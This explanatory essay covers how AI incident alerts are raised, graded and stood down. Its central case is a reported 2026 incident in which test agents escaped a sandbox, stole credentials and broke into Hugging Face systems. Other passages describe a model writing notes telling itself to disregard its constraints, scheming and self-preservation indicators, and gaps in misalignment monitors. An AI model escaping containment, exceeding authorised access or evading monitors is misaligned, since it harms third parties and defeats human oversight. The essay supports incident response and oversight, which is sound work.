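# How Alerts About AI Incidents Are Raised, Passed On and Stood Down

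## What an AI incident alert is, and what an alert state does

An AI incident alert is a signal that an artificial intelligence system may be doing harm, or may have gone beyond the limits its operators set, and that someone needs to decide what to do. The practice is new, and proposals for it draw heavily on public health, finance and nuclear safety, which have used alerts for decades. The matter became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes several cases, including this one, in which a model acted against real systems without authorisation.

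An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident, but someone stopped it or it failed by chance. The OECD, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards", so a model that copied itself onto a forbidden server and did nothing there would have created only a hazard. The wider definition above works better for alerts, because the person raising one seldom knows yet whether harm has followed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of someone removing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The developer can see the weights leave but cannot see the machines where they are used afterwards.

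An alert is a message, such as one that wakes an engineer at three in the morning, and it has served its purpose once somebody has read it. An alert state is an organisation's level of readiness, which has actions attached to it and lasts until someone changes it. For example, an alert state might include a rule that no agent may access the internet until the security team has finished its review.

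### Sharing, reporting, responding and standing ready

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) covers three activities that people who discuss AI incidents tend to confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Information sharing is the continuous exchange of findings about threats and weaknesses among companies, researchers and governments before anything has gone wrong, and it lasts only as long as they trust one another. Incident reporting starts after an event that meets defined criteria. The report goes one way, typically from a company to a public authority, and generally because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it in real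 time, led by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

The Forum has practical reasons for keeping these apart. Companies will share less if sharing information in a forum creates a legal duty to report it. And a law that requires companies to report does not by itself provide people who can act on the reports.

An alert state is the condition an organisation is in while its people share information, report, respond or wait, and it is distinct from those activities. A company with a credible tip that somebody plans to steal its weights may go to a raised state with nothing yet to report and no incident to respond to. Another may file its report a week after the event, while in a normal state. The distinction matters most when responders have contained the problem but nobody has decided whether it is safe to lower the alert state. The Forum's brief does not cover that decision,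 which is typical, as researchers and companies have written much more about raising alerts than about lowering them.

Near misses are hard to place in these categories. The Forum would have many of them reported voluntarily, for fear that broad mandatory duties would produce so many reports that serious ones were missed. Its members would bear those duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the concern is fair. Gomez and colleagues, who designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, include one for near misses that expose a weakness other systems may share. Such an event leads to what they call an alert, one grade below full escalation. A company can accept both positions, because an event that meets no legal reporting threshold can still be ample reason to raise the alert state.

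### Readiness, danger and DEFCON

The best-known alert state is DEFCON, the scale of US military readiness that runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. The United States and Canada agreed on it in 1959, after muddled communications in a joint air-defence exercise. Air & Space Magazine's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear “Incoming!”* explains that a move to a more urgent level triggers a set of scripted plans, so commanders do not have to invent their measures in a crisis. Because the plans are bundled, the move can also have unwanted side effects. On 11 September 2001 the military went to DEFCON 3, which it knew to be a poor fit for hijacked airliners, because, according to the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, that was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of its bases. The change also shut the blast doors at the Cheyenne Mountain command complex,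 put bomber and missile bases on short notice, and limited the movements of the president and vice president. An AI company can copy the scripted plans, along with their side effects, but its alerts are often about its own product rather than an opponent. Governments set their readiness against other states, and the declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) show American leaders using alerts almost routinely, ostensibly to deter adversaries or to support diplomacy.

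Self-reset, in which the developer whose system caused an alert decides when to return to normal, is disputed because the developer is judging its own work and gets its product back if the judgement is favourable. A commander who lowers DEFCON is not in that position, having had no hand in building the other side's missiles. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* leaves it to accountable officials to make choices such as whether to warn foreign counterparts, on the ground that technical expertise alone cannot settle them.

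An alert scale may also measure danger instead of readiness. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 that track how widely signs of loss of control have appeared in research and in deployed systems. It separates "indicators", behaviours that could in theory signal loss of control, from "indications", which are documented cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes its definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A rise in the warning level means that the signs have become more widespread, but it does not determine what staff on duty should switch off.

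Many people in New Zealand misread a scale in a similar way in December 2019, after a deadly eruption at the White Island volcano. The official alert level, on a scale of 0 to 5, was 2 when the volcano erupted, rose briefly to 4 and fell to 3 later that day. That same week, government scientists said another such eruption was becoming more likely. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* explains that the level was never a prediction, though people might assume it was. Whether an organisation has lowered its alert too soon depends partly on what it meant the number to measure.

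### Two meanings of escalation

"Escalation" can mean passing an alert to a higher authority or raising its level, and either can happen without the other. Suppose an AI agent on an overnight coding test finds a password in a file and uses it to log in to a server outside the test. The company's rules allow the engineer on duty to raise the alert from level 1 to level 2, which cuts every test agent off from the network, and she does so without waking anyone. Suppose instead that the agent has already stopped, but the server may belong to a customer. The engineer leaves the alert at level 1 but calls the head of security to pass it on, because only he may open the customer's records.

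Some schemes tie the two acts together. Gruetzemacher's ladder of measures against a hostile AI system starts with isolating a single system, moves to disrupting networks, and ends with shutting down infrastructure. Each step needs authorisation from a higher level of decision-maker than the last. Gomez and colleagues use "escalate" more narrowly, for incidents that call for international coordination. Saying that a company "escalated" an incident is therefore nearly useless without saying to whom, or to what level.

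### From normal to closed

The whole procedure can be described as a small state machine, which lists the states an alert can be in and the events that move it from one state to the next. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that raises an alert or moves it to another level. A reporting point is a named person or team that receives alerts and must act on them, pass them on or dismiss them. This description is simplified, and real procedures differ in the names they use and in who makes each decision.

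| Transition | What causes it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to under assessment | A trigger fires, or a person reports something odd | The person who notices, or whoever set the automatic trigger beforehand |
| Under assessment to normal | An innocent explanation holds up | The reporting point |
| Under assessment to confirmed at a level | The evidence meets the criteria for that level | The incident lead on duty |
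| Confirmed to a higher level | New evidence arrives, or containment fails | The incident lead, or a superior where the rules reserve that level |
| Confirmed to lowered | The conditions for relaxing hold | The person with authority over the current level |
| Lowered back to confirmed | The behaviour returns, or a check fails | The incident lead |
| Lowered to closed | The cause is gone and the restored system passes its checks | A senior executive or an outside body, depending on the scheme |

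Once the alert is closed, the organisation is back in its normal state.

Dismissal is also one of the decisions in the table. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The discarded incidents included an alleged terrorist plot involving ricin and a case in which people had failed to pass on a credible warning. "Discard" there means only that no international response is necessary, so a national authority or a company might rightly treat the same event as an emergency. The eight criteria cover only whether to raise or escalate an alert, not when to stand it down.

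"Lowered" and "closed" need separate rows because an organisation can relax its emergency measures well before it is sure the threat is over. An example of a lowered state is the diagnostic "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher recommends for systems returning from a halt, until someone has completely verified that the threat is gone. A stand-down is any lowering by one or more levels, and a reset is a stand-down all the way to normal.

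Designers have ways to stop an alert from returning to normal unattended. A latching alert stays on after its trigger has cleared, until someone with authority lowers it. Hysteresis means setting the threshold for lowering an alert below the threshold for raising it. If ten blocked break-out attempts in an hour raise the level, the rule might require fewer than three before anyone lowers it. With a single threshold of ten, a count that alternates between nine and eleven would flip the state every hour.

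A circuit breaker is an automatic halt, fixed in advance and designed to reset quickly, like the pause in share trading after a steep fall. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems that trigger one another faster than people can follow, but he wants measures against a hostile system to stay in force until verification is complete. He concedes that the two kinds of case can overlap. This is most difficult during assessment, when the people on duty may have no good evidence of which kind they face, yet the answer already determines how the alert may later be stood down.

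### Reversible states, irreversible effects

An alert state is reversible if the organisation can leave it with its systems as they were before. This depends largely on the measures that come with the alert level. Staff can restore an agent's suspended credentials in minutes, but not working files that were deleted without a copy. Reversal also requires someone with the authority to order it and a way to check that it is safe. If either is missing, the measure stays in place even when it is technically reversible.

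Lowering an alert level does not undo the alert's effects in the outside world. Gomez and colleagues judge the irreversibility of an incident in four successive layers: containment, then the restoration of control, of the technical state, and of the state of society. They apply these layers to the incident, but the layers fit the alert's own effects just as well. A company that halts a model for two days may have it running again within an hour of the halt ending, but a clinic that depended on the model will still have gone two days without it.

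In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an intruder set off the alarms at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota. A sentry fired at it, and the alarm spread to other bases. According to *How One Black Bear Almost Set Off World War III*, most of them soon stood down because the intruder was probably a black bear. But at Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake had set off the klaxon that signalled a Soviet attack, and the pilots started their engines. In Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, the political scientist Scott Sagan recounts how a commander at Volk Field telephoned Duluth for confirmation, then sped onto the runway with his lights flashing, shouting at the pilots not to launch. The alert was easy to cancel, but a launch might not have been, and the all-clear had to reach every place the alarm had reached.

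### Four ways to be wrong

An organisation deciding whether to raise an alert can miss an incident, or it can raise a false alarm, which is an alert raised when there was neither an incident nor a near miss. Once an alert is in place, the organisation can stand down too early, while the danger persists, or too late, long after the danger has passed.

*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) measures some of these errors by comparing official alert levels with the course of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. In 39 per cent of the eruptions the observatory never raised the level, and in another 39 per cent it did so only after the eruption had begun. In 14 per cent it raised the level beforehand but not far enough. Only 5 per cent had a timely alert. In the remaining 3 per cent, or five eruptions, the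 observatory raised the level but lowered it again before the volcano erupted. That percentage understates the problem of early stand-down, because an observatory can lower a level too early only if it has first raised it. Observatories had raised the level before 43 of the eruptions, so about one in nine of those alerts was stood down too early. Five cases are few, however, and the rate may not apply to AI incidents.

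False alarms are harder to count because people disagree about what counts as one. A third of the alerts in the same study were not followed by an eruption. Winson and colleagues class these as appropriate because reports from the time showed real unrest under the volcano. Counting them this way raises the share of accurate alerts from 19 to 55 per cent. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated 73,000 people for nine months, but the expected eruption did not happen. Some volcanologists called the evacuation a failure, while a 2014 probabilistic analysis by Hincks and colleagues found the decision appropriate given the uncertainty at the time. The same disagreement is likely whenever an AI agent tries to break out of a test environment and fails. Under the definitions above, that attempt is a near miss, so it was right to raise the alert.

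Standing down too early is like missing the incident, but with people also having been told that the danger is over. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before the threat is gone puts everyone back where they were before containment began. He imagines a hostile system that leaves dormant copies of itself on consumer devices and restarts once the restrictions ease. That scenario is hypothetical, but the same problem can arise in a more ordinary way, without hostile intent, if a faulty agent gets its network access back before anyone has fixed the fault.

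Standing down too late means lost service and tired staff, and Air & Space Magazine notes that military alerts staged too often exhaust the troops. It is also the error that leaves the least trace. A missed incident tends to do visible damage eventually, and people often find what caused a false alarm. Winson and colleagues sorted alerts into six patterns, none of which is an alert that stayed up too long. When nothing happens under a raised alert state, the danger may have passed or the measures may be holding it back, and the people on watch may have no way to tell which until they lower the level.

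## How an alert is raised, and by whom

OpenAI's staff and security tools detected its agents misbehaving several times before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and once more afterwards. None of those alerts was about the attack. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week after it ended, when it compared evidence with Hugging Face. The dates, given in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, are a good test for any alert scheme because the evidence was spread across several people and tools.

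### The Hugging Face case

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. As early as May, an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet where the rules forbade it. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

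On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out a shared store of software packages. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that someone had gained administrator rights over the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that agents were passing messages to one another, or why that mattered.

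From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into some of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity linked to internal accounts, with no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. Responders investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline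 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the sequence. OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its responders investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but each time they dealt only with the part of the problem in front of them. The alert of 19 July was triggered by agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which according to the company played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It exposed the attack only because people kept asking where the files had come from, which shows that an alert can help uncover an incident even if whoever raises it is wrong about what is going on.

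### What automated monitors can catch

The tools that produced those alerts monitored networks and accounts. OpenAI also had monitors for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, such as deceiving them or acting without authorisation. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company was not running those monitors on the July tests. OpenAI has since expanded them a good deal. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of four automated layers backed by human responders.

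OpenAI first runs the check that uses the least compute, a set of activation probes. These are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also passes on a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because it is still working out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Next, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent goes through the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to reconstruct events. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before it alerts a person.

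According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn can therefore go unchecked for some time, and OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

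Monitors like these cover events that nobody outside a company could notice. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), an unreleased research model wrote instructions to disregard its normal constraints into its own notes. No customer had access to that model, and it had harmed no one who might have complained.

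What the monitors miss depends partly on where their owner installs them and partly on the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Nobody can intimidate a monitor, but the people in charge of it can set its threshold too high or leave it off for a test that seems routine. An engineer tired of false alarms might do either in good faith.

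OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents broke into Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying it believes its responders could have stopped the agents well before they reached outside services. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

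Even an independent check would leave a lot open. OpenAI expanded its monitors because of this incident, so it would have been very surprising if they had missed it, and catching it is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of incident. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and lists monitoring and adversarial audits alongside them. The replay figures also leave out how many other alerts would have reached the same team in those days. Someone also has to act on a warning, and the staff on call had one on 27 June but let the test continue.

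Any replay is also limited because recorded agents do exactly what they did the first time. If responders had cut the live agents off after half an hour, the agents might have stopped or looked for another way out. OpenAI's July records give some reason to think they would have kept trying, since agents found a new way onto the internet the day after testing resumed.

The September event is better evidence because nobody scripted it. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the run was still under way at that point. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to strengthen containment. Still, this is one case, reported by the company that built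 the monitors, and an escape they missed would be known only if someone had found it another way.

### Why most alerts are false

Serious incidents are rare among a developer's model runs, so most alerts can be false even when the monitor is good. As an invented example, suppose a developer runs its agents 100,000 times a day and 10 of those runs involve something serious. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day the monitor flags 9.5 serious runs and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alerts are real.

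A person checking the alerts by hand would clear more than fifty false ones for every real one, and might well start to expect the next one to be false. So the developer adds a second filter, which passes on 90 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Serious runs | Harmless runs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in a day | 10 | 99,990 | – |
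| After the monitor | 9.5 | 500 | about 2% |
| After the second filter | 8.55 | 10 | about 46% |

With the filter, the staff have fewer than 20 alerts a day, and nearly half are real. But the filter also misses about one serious case a day, on top of the one that the monitor misses every two days. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm the missed cases can do. It probably is if the serious runs are mostly agents that cheat on a coding exercise. If one of them is an agent inside another company's servers, the developer may prefer to drop the filter and hire more people.

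The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common serious cases are. With one serious run a day instead of ten, only about 0.2 per cent of the same monitor's alerts are real, and the second filter raises that to only about 8 per cent. The second filter's performance is also easy to overestimate, because its figures have to hold for the alerts the monitor has already raised, which are the ones that look most suspicious. A filter that reads the same written reasoning as the monitor may well make the same mistakes.

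A random sample of unflagged traffic, like the 5 per cent that OpenAI passes on, is mainly useful for letting the developer estimate, over many months, roughly how much the first layer misses. It helps little in finding individual missed cases. In the example, the monitor misses one serious run every two days, so the sample would include one about every 40 days and would add some 5,000 runs a day to review.

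Asianet Newsable, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are reviewing tens of thousands of events in which evaluators considered their models' behavior problematic. The companies can carry out hundreds of thousands of runs, so problems in a small percentage of them would be enough to produce that total. The monitor in the example would raise about 46,000 alerts in three months, of which fewer than 900 would be real. The reported total isn't comparable to that alert count, and it gives little indication of how many events were dangerous. Someone has already judged the reported events problematic, whereas raw alerts are unreviewed, and some of the events come from red-team tests, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

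An alert is more credible when it comes from a setting where trouble is common. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape the sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one adversarial test, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. If every such attempt counts as serious, about three in four of the example monitor's alerts in that test would be correct, even without a second filter. The same alert needs more checking in ordinary use, although a real incident there may be more dangerous.

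### Staff, evaluators and users

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares how nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, collect incident reports. It describes a reporting system by seven features: its purpose, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is voluntary, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the receiver does next. The paper leaves out whistleblowing and focuses mainly on learning from incidents after they are over, but its findings on who reports and why people keep quiet also apply to urgent alerts.

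A developer's staff can notice things that its monitors were not built to look for. They know which experiments are running, and can tell when a result is too good or a log is too short. But each team knows mainly its own work. OpenAI's internal team saw the agents' message board around 26 May, and nearly six weeks later the leaders of incident response still did not know about it. OpenAI now plans a single protocol under which employees' observations and automated alerts go through the same assessment.

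Fear also stops staff from reporting. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept their reports out of court. An AI researcher may also worry about delaying a colleague's launch or looking foolish over a false alarm. If a manager is the obstacle, the employee needs another way to report. Some aviation reporting schemes partner with labour unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

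Outside evaluators test models for a developer or independently. They can compare models from several companies, and Wei and Heim expect that some hazards will be found only by experts and red-teamers like them. But they can only examine models they have access to. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that only a small number of people at OpenAI used. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, examined its behaviour after the incident, with the company's cooperation. An evaluator that relies on a developer for future access may also hesitate to report an alarming but uncertain finding to anyone else, though I know of no count of how often this happens.

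Users see what a model does in millions of ordinary situations that no tester would think of, but they seldom see why it does it. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A user who came across her own picture would know that something had gone wrong, but would be unlikely to guess that an agent had put it there. Wei and Heim find that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was. An open form, though, fills up with complaints about the product, and someone has to find the reports of dangerous events among them.

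### Victims, rivals and governments

An affected third party has the best evidence of harm but often knows little about the cause. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems, but only OpenAI could connect the intruder to a particular test. Some third parties may not notice an incident at all. In July the agents also stored stolen credentials in an account belonging to another company's customer, and OpenAI identified the account by analysing the files its agents had left there.

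Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, because reporting a break-in means admitting that it happened. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting breaches, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Hugging Face went public within three days of the end of the attack. If it had kept quiet, OpenAI would still have had the alert of 19 July and the credentials, and would presumably have contacted Hugging Face anyway, but the disclosure gave both companies something to compare.

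Other developers can recognise this kind of incident and search their own records for it. Anthropic did so after the July attack and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A rival cannot look inside anyone else's network, so searching its own records is probably the most useful thing it can do with an alert. But competition discourages developers from passing alerts on. A company that reports its own failure gives its rivals an advantage, and one that reports a rival's failure may seem commercially motivated. Wei and Heim add that it is unclear how antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, applies to sharing safety information.

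Governments can combine reports from companies that do not talk to one another and add intelligence that no company has. They have also been victims themselves. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website and tried to hack American government sites, according to a Reuters report carried by Asianet Newsable. But governments lack a view of unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, argued after the July attack that they need to know what companies are building and cannot rely on companies to volunteer it. A government body may also have its own motives for not asking. An agency that has just approved a model, for example, is unlikely to want to hear that it has escaped. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid soliciting reports that they expect to reflect badly on them.

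### Taking in an alert

A developer or public body must choose between one reporting channel for everybody and several for different groups. Wei and Heim lean towards wide coverage, which can mean several systems or one system with a different form for each kind of reporter. They give the example of pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all hold some of the information. But a company that has just been attacked should not have to work out which reporting requirement applies. Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity as a warning, because 22 American federal agencies have set at least 45 requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

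People should be able to raise urgent alerts in several ways, but every alert should reach the same team, with someone on duty who can compare the reports. A user could fill in a web form, an engineer could press a button in her usual software, and another company's security staff could call a phone number. OpenAI's problem in early July was that nobody was responsible for comparing different people's observations of the same agents, rather than a shortage of channels.

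What people are willing to report depends partly on who runs the reporting channel. Wei and Heim find that systems for learning and systems for assigning blame rarely work well together, because people will not volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. The usual model of a good voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporter's identity from each report, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use a report to punish anyone. NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much easier to persuade to take part.

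In open reporting, everyone can know who the reporter is. In confidential reporting only the receiver knows, and in anonymous reporting nobody does. Anonymity protects an employee who fears reprisals, but it suits an urgent alert less well, because the responder may need to ask the reporter a question, such as which machine was involved. Some anonymous systems let the receiver send questions back through a coded mailbox, which removes part of the difficulty. For an event still in progress, a confidential channel is usually the better default, with an anonymous one for people who would otherwise say nothing.

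An alert can be very short. The responder needs to know what someone observed, when, which system or account it concerned, whether it is still going on, and how to reach the person who noticed. Technical identifiers, such as server names and account names, should have their own field. OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to see that they were investigating the same event because of a server name, matching credentials and a shared account. An explanation of the cause is useful but can come later. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents the law could similarly require a first report shortly after discovery and let organisations add details later. An alert should be even easier to send than that first report.

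No one should have to prove that an incident has happened, or that it was harmful, before raising an alert. On 19 July OpenAI had no evidence of an attack on an outside company, and it could get that evidence only by investigating. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, so a rule that required proof of harm would have excluded most of them. A demand for proof also suits people who would rather not report. In disputes with the American road safety regulator, car manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles over the defects it had disputed.

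A rule can instead require staff to justify continuing an activity after an alert. Under the rules that OpenAI set out in August, its most severe automated alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as severe under such a rule, the responder would have needed a good reason to let the test continue, rather than a good reason to stop it. The rule works only if false alarms are fairly few. With 500 a day, the company would either be pausing its work constantly or dismissing alerts with very little thought, and I suspect it would start dismissing them first.

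### Acting on unofficial reports

Public health already has rules for warnings that come from someone other than the party responsible for giving them. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks, but they can be slow to do so for fear of losing trade and tourism. Article 9 therefore lets the WHO consider reports from other sources, such as a doctor's message or a newspaper story. The WHO must assess these reports, and before acting on them it must consult the country concerned and try to obtain verification. It must normally share the reports with member countries, and it may keep a source confidential only with good justification.

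Under Article 10, an unproven rumour is enough for the WHO to start an official inquiry by asking the government about it. The government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever information it has, but the inquiry does not necessarily end if it fails to reply. The WHO then offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses, the WHO may share the information it holds with other countries when the risk is great enough to justify it.

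WHO can ask a country about a possible outbreak before the country reports it, but this does not guarantee a quick answer. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff picked up public reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They asked the Chinese authorities about it on 1 January and received information on 3 January. WHO could not compel a faster or fuller answer.

No body has this role for AI incidents across the industry. If one had existed in July 2026, it could have responded to Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July by asking every large developer whether the intruder was theirs. OpenAI would probably have first answered no in good faith, since on 17 July its staff were still asking Hugging Face about their own data. The question would still have been useful because it required a search. When the two companies compared their evidence on 20 July, they found the match in less than a day.

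## How the level of an alert is set

The team that receives an alert has to decide how serious it is, usually before anyone knows exactly what has happened. OpenAI's responders faced this decision on 5 July with the break-in at the shared package store. They could grade it by the damage so far, which was an outage on an internal service, or by what an intruder with those rights could do next, which was much worse.

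### What a level can measure

A level can measure the harm an incident has done, the harm it could still do, how good the evidence is, how far the problem has spread, or how hard it would be to regain control. These measures often give different levels for the same incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case from January 2026 in which security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In under three minutes they had about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the keys that let software use an account. Their responsible disclosure contained the problem within hours.

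| What the level measures | Facts of the Moltbook case | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | The people who got in were researchers | 2 to 3 out of 5 |
| Harm possible | Thieves could have taken money and private data | 4 to 5 out of 5 |
| Confidence in the evidence | The researchers saw the data themselves | High |
| Spread | One platform | Low |
| Difficulty of regaining control | Containment took hours | Low |

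The two numerical grades come from the paper, and the others follow from the facts of the case. Harm done is the easiest to check, but by the time it is high, the best moment to act has often passed. Possible harm can be seen earlier but is easier to exaggerate. Spread mainly helps responders decide whom to warn, and the difficulty of regaining control mainly helps them decide how fast to move. Unlike the other four, confidence describes what the responders know rather than the incident itself.

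A scale that combines possible harm with confidence in the evidence can rise even as the danger falls. Suppose a company suspects that an agent has copied customer files to an outside server. At 9 a.m. it rates the possible harm 4 out of 5, but its confidence only 1 out of 5 because the evidence is thin. By noon staff have proof that the agent did copy the files, and also that the files held only test data, so possible harm falls to 1 and confidence rises to 5. The alert level goes up whether the company averages the two scores (from 2.5 to 3), multiplies them (from 4 to 5) or takes the higher one (also from 4 to 5).

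Multiplying harm by probability is sound in principle, but it needs quantities, and levels are only ranks. If a level 4 loss is a thousand times as large as a level 1 loss, and a confidence of 1 means a 20 per cent chance, then the expected loss fell from 200 units at nine o'clock to 1 unit at noon, even though the multiplied score went up.

Two careful people using a mixed scale can also assign different levels to the same facts if they weight the measures differently. It is safer to record the measures separately and base the level on one of them, or on the answer to one practical question.

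### The loss-of-control warning levels

In a February 2026 proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out warning levels that mix different measures. The levels are based on seven indicators of loss of control. Four are scheming (covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply), manipulation, deception, and self-preserving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. The other three are acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere, and drifting away from safe behaviour after deployment. In the criteria, "production" means real use rather than research or testing.

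| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs of loss of control in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; behaviour in deployed systems remains sporadic |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments or uses; two or more indicators together in one system or context; behaviour that used to be sporadic becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
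| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms, including containment, are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals autonomously, with cascading effects on connected systems or critical infrastructure |

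Levels 1 to 3 mostly measure spread. Level 4 adds harm and concealment, and level 5 adds the failure of control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma instead explains the step from level 3 to level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can intervene and change course at level 3, but that ability may start to break down at level 4.

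The criteria for level 4 are not a very good test of whether an incident can be reversed, because only one of them, the undermining of safety mechanisms, directly concerns it. A fault that causes widespread incidents may be easy to reverse if every copy of the model gets its updates from one company, but it may be impossible to recall even one copy hidden on a stranger's server.

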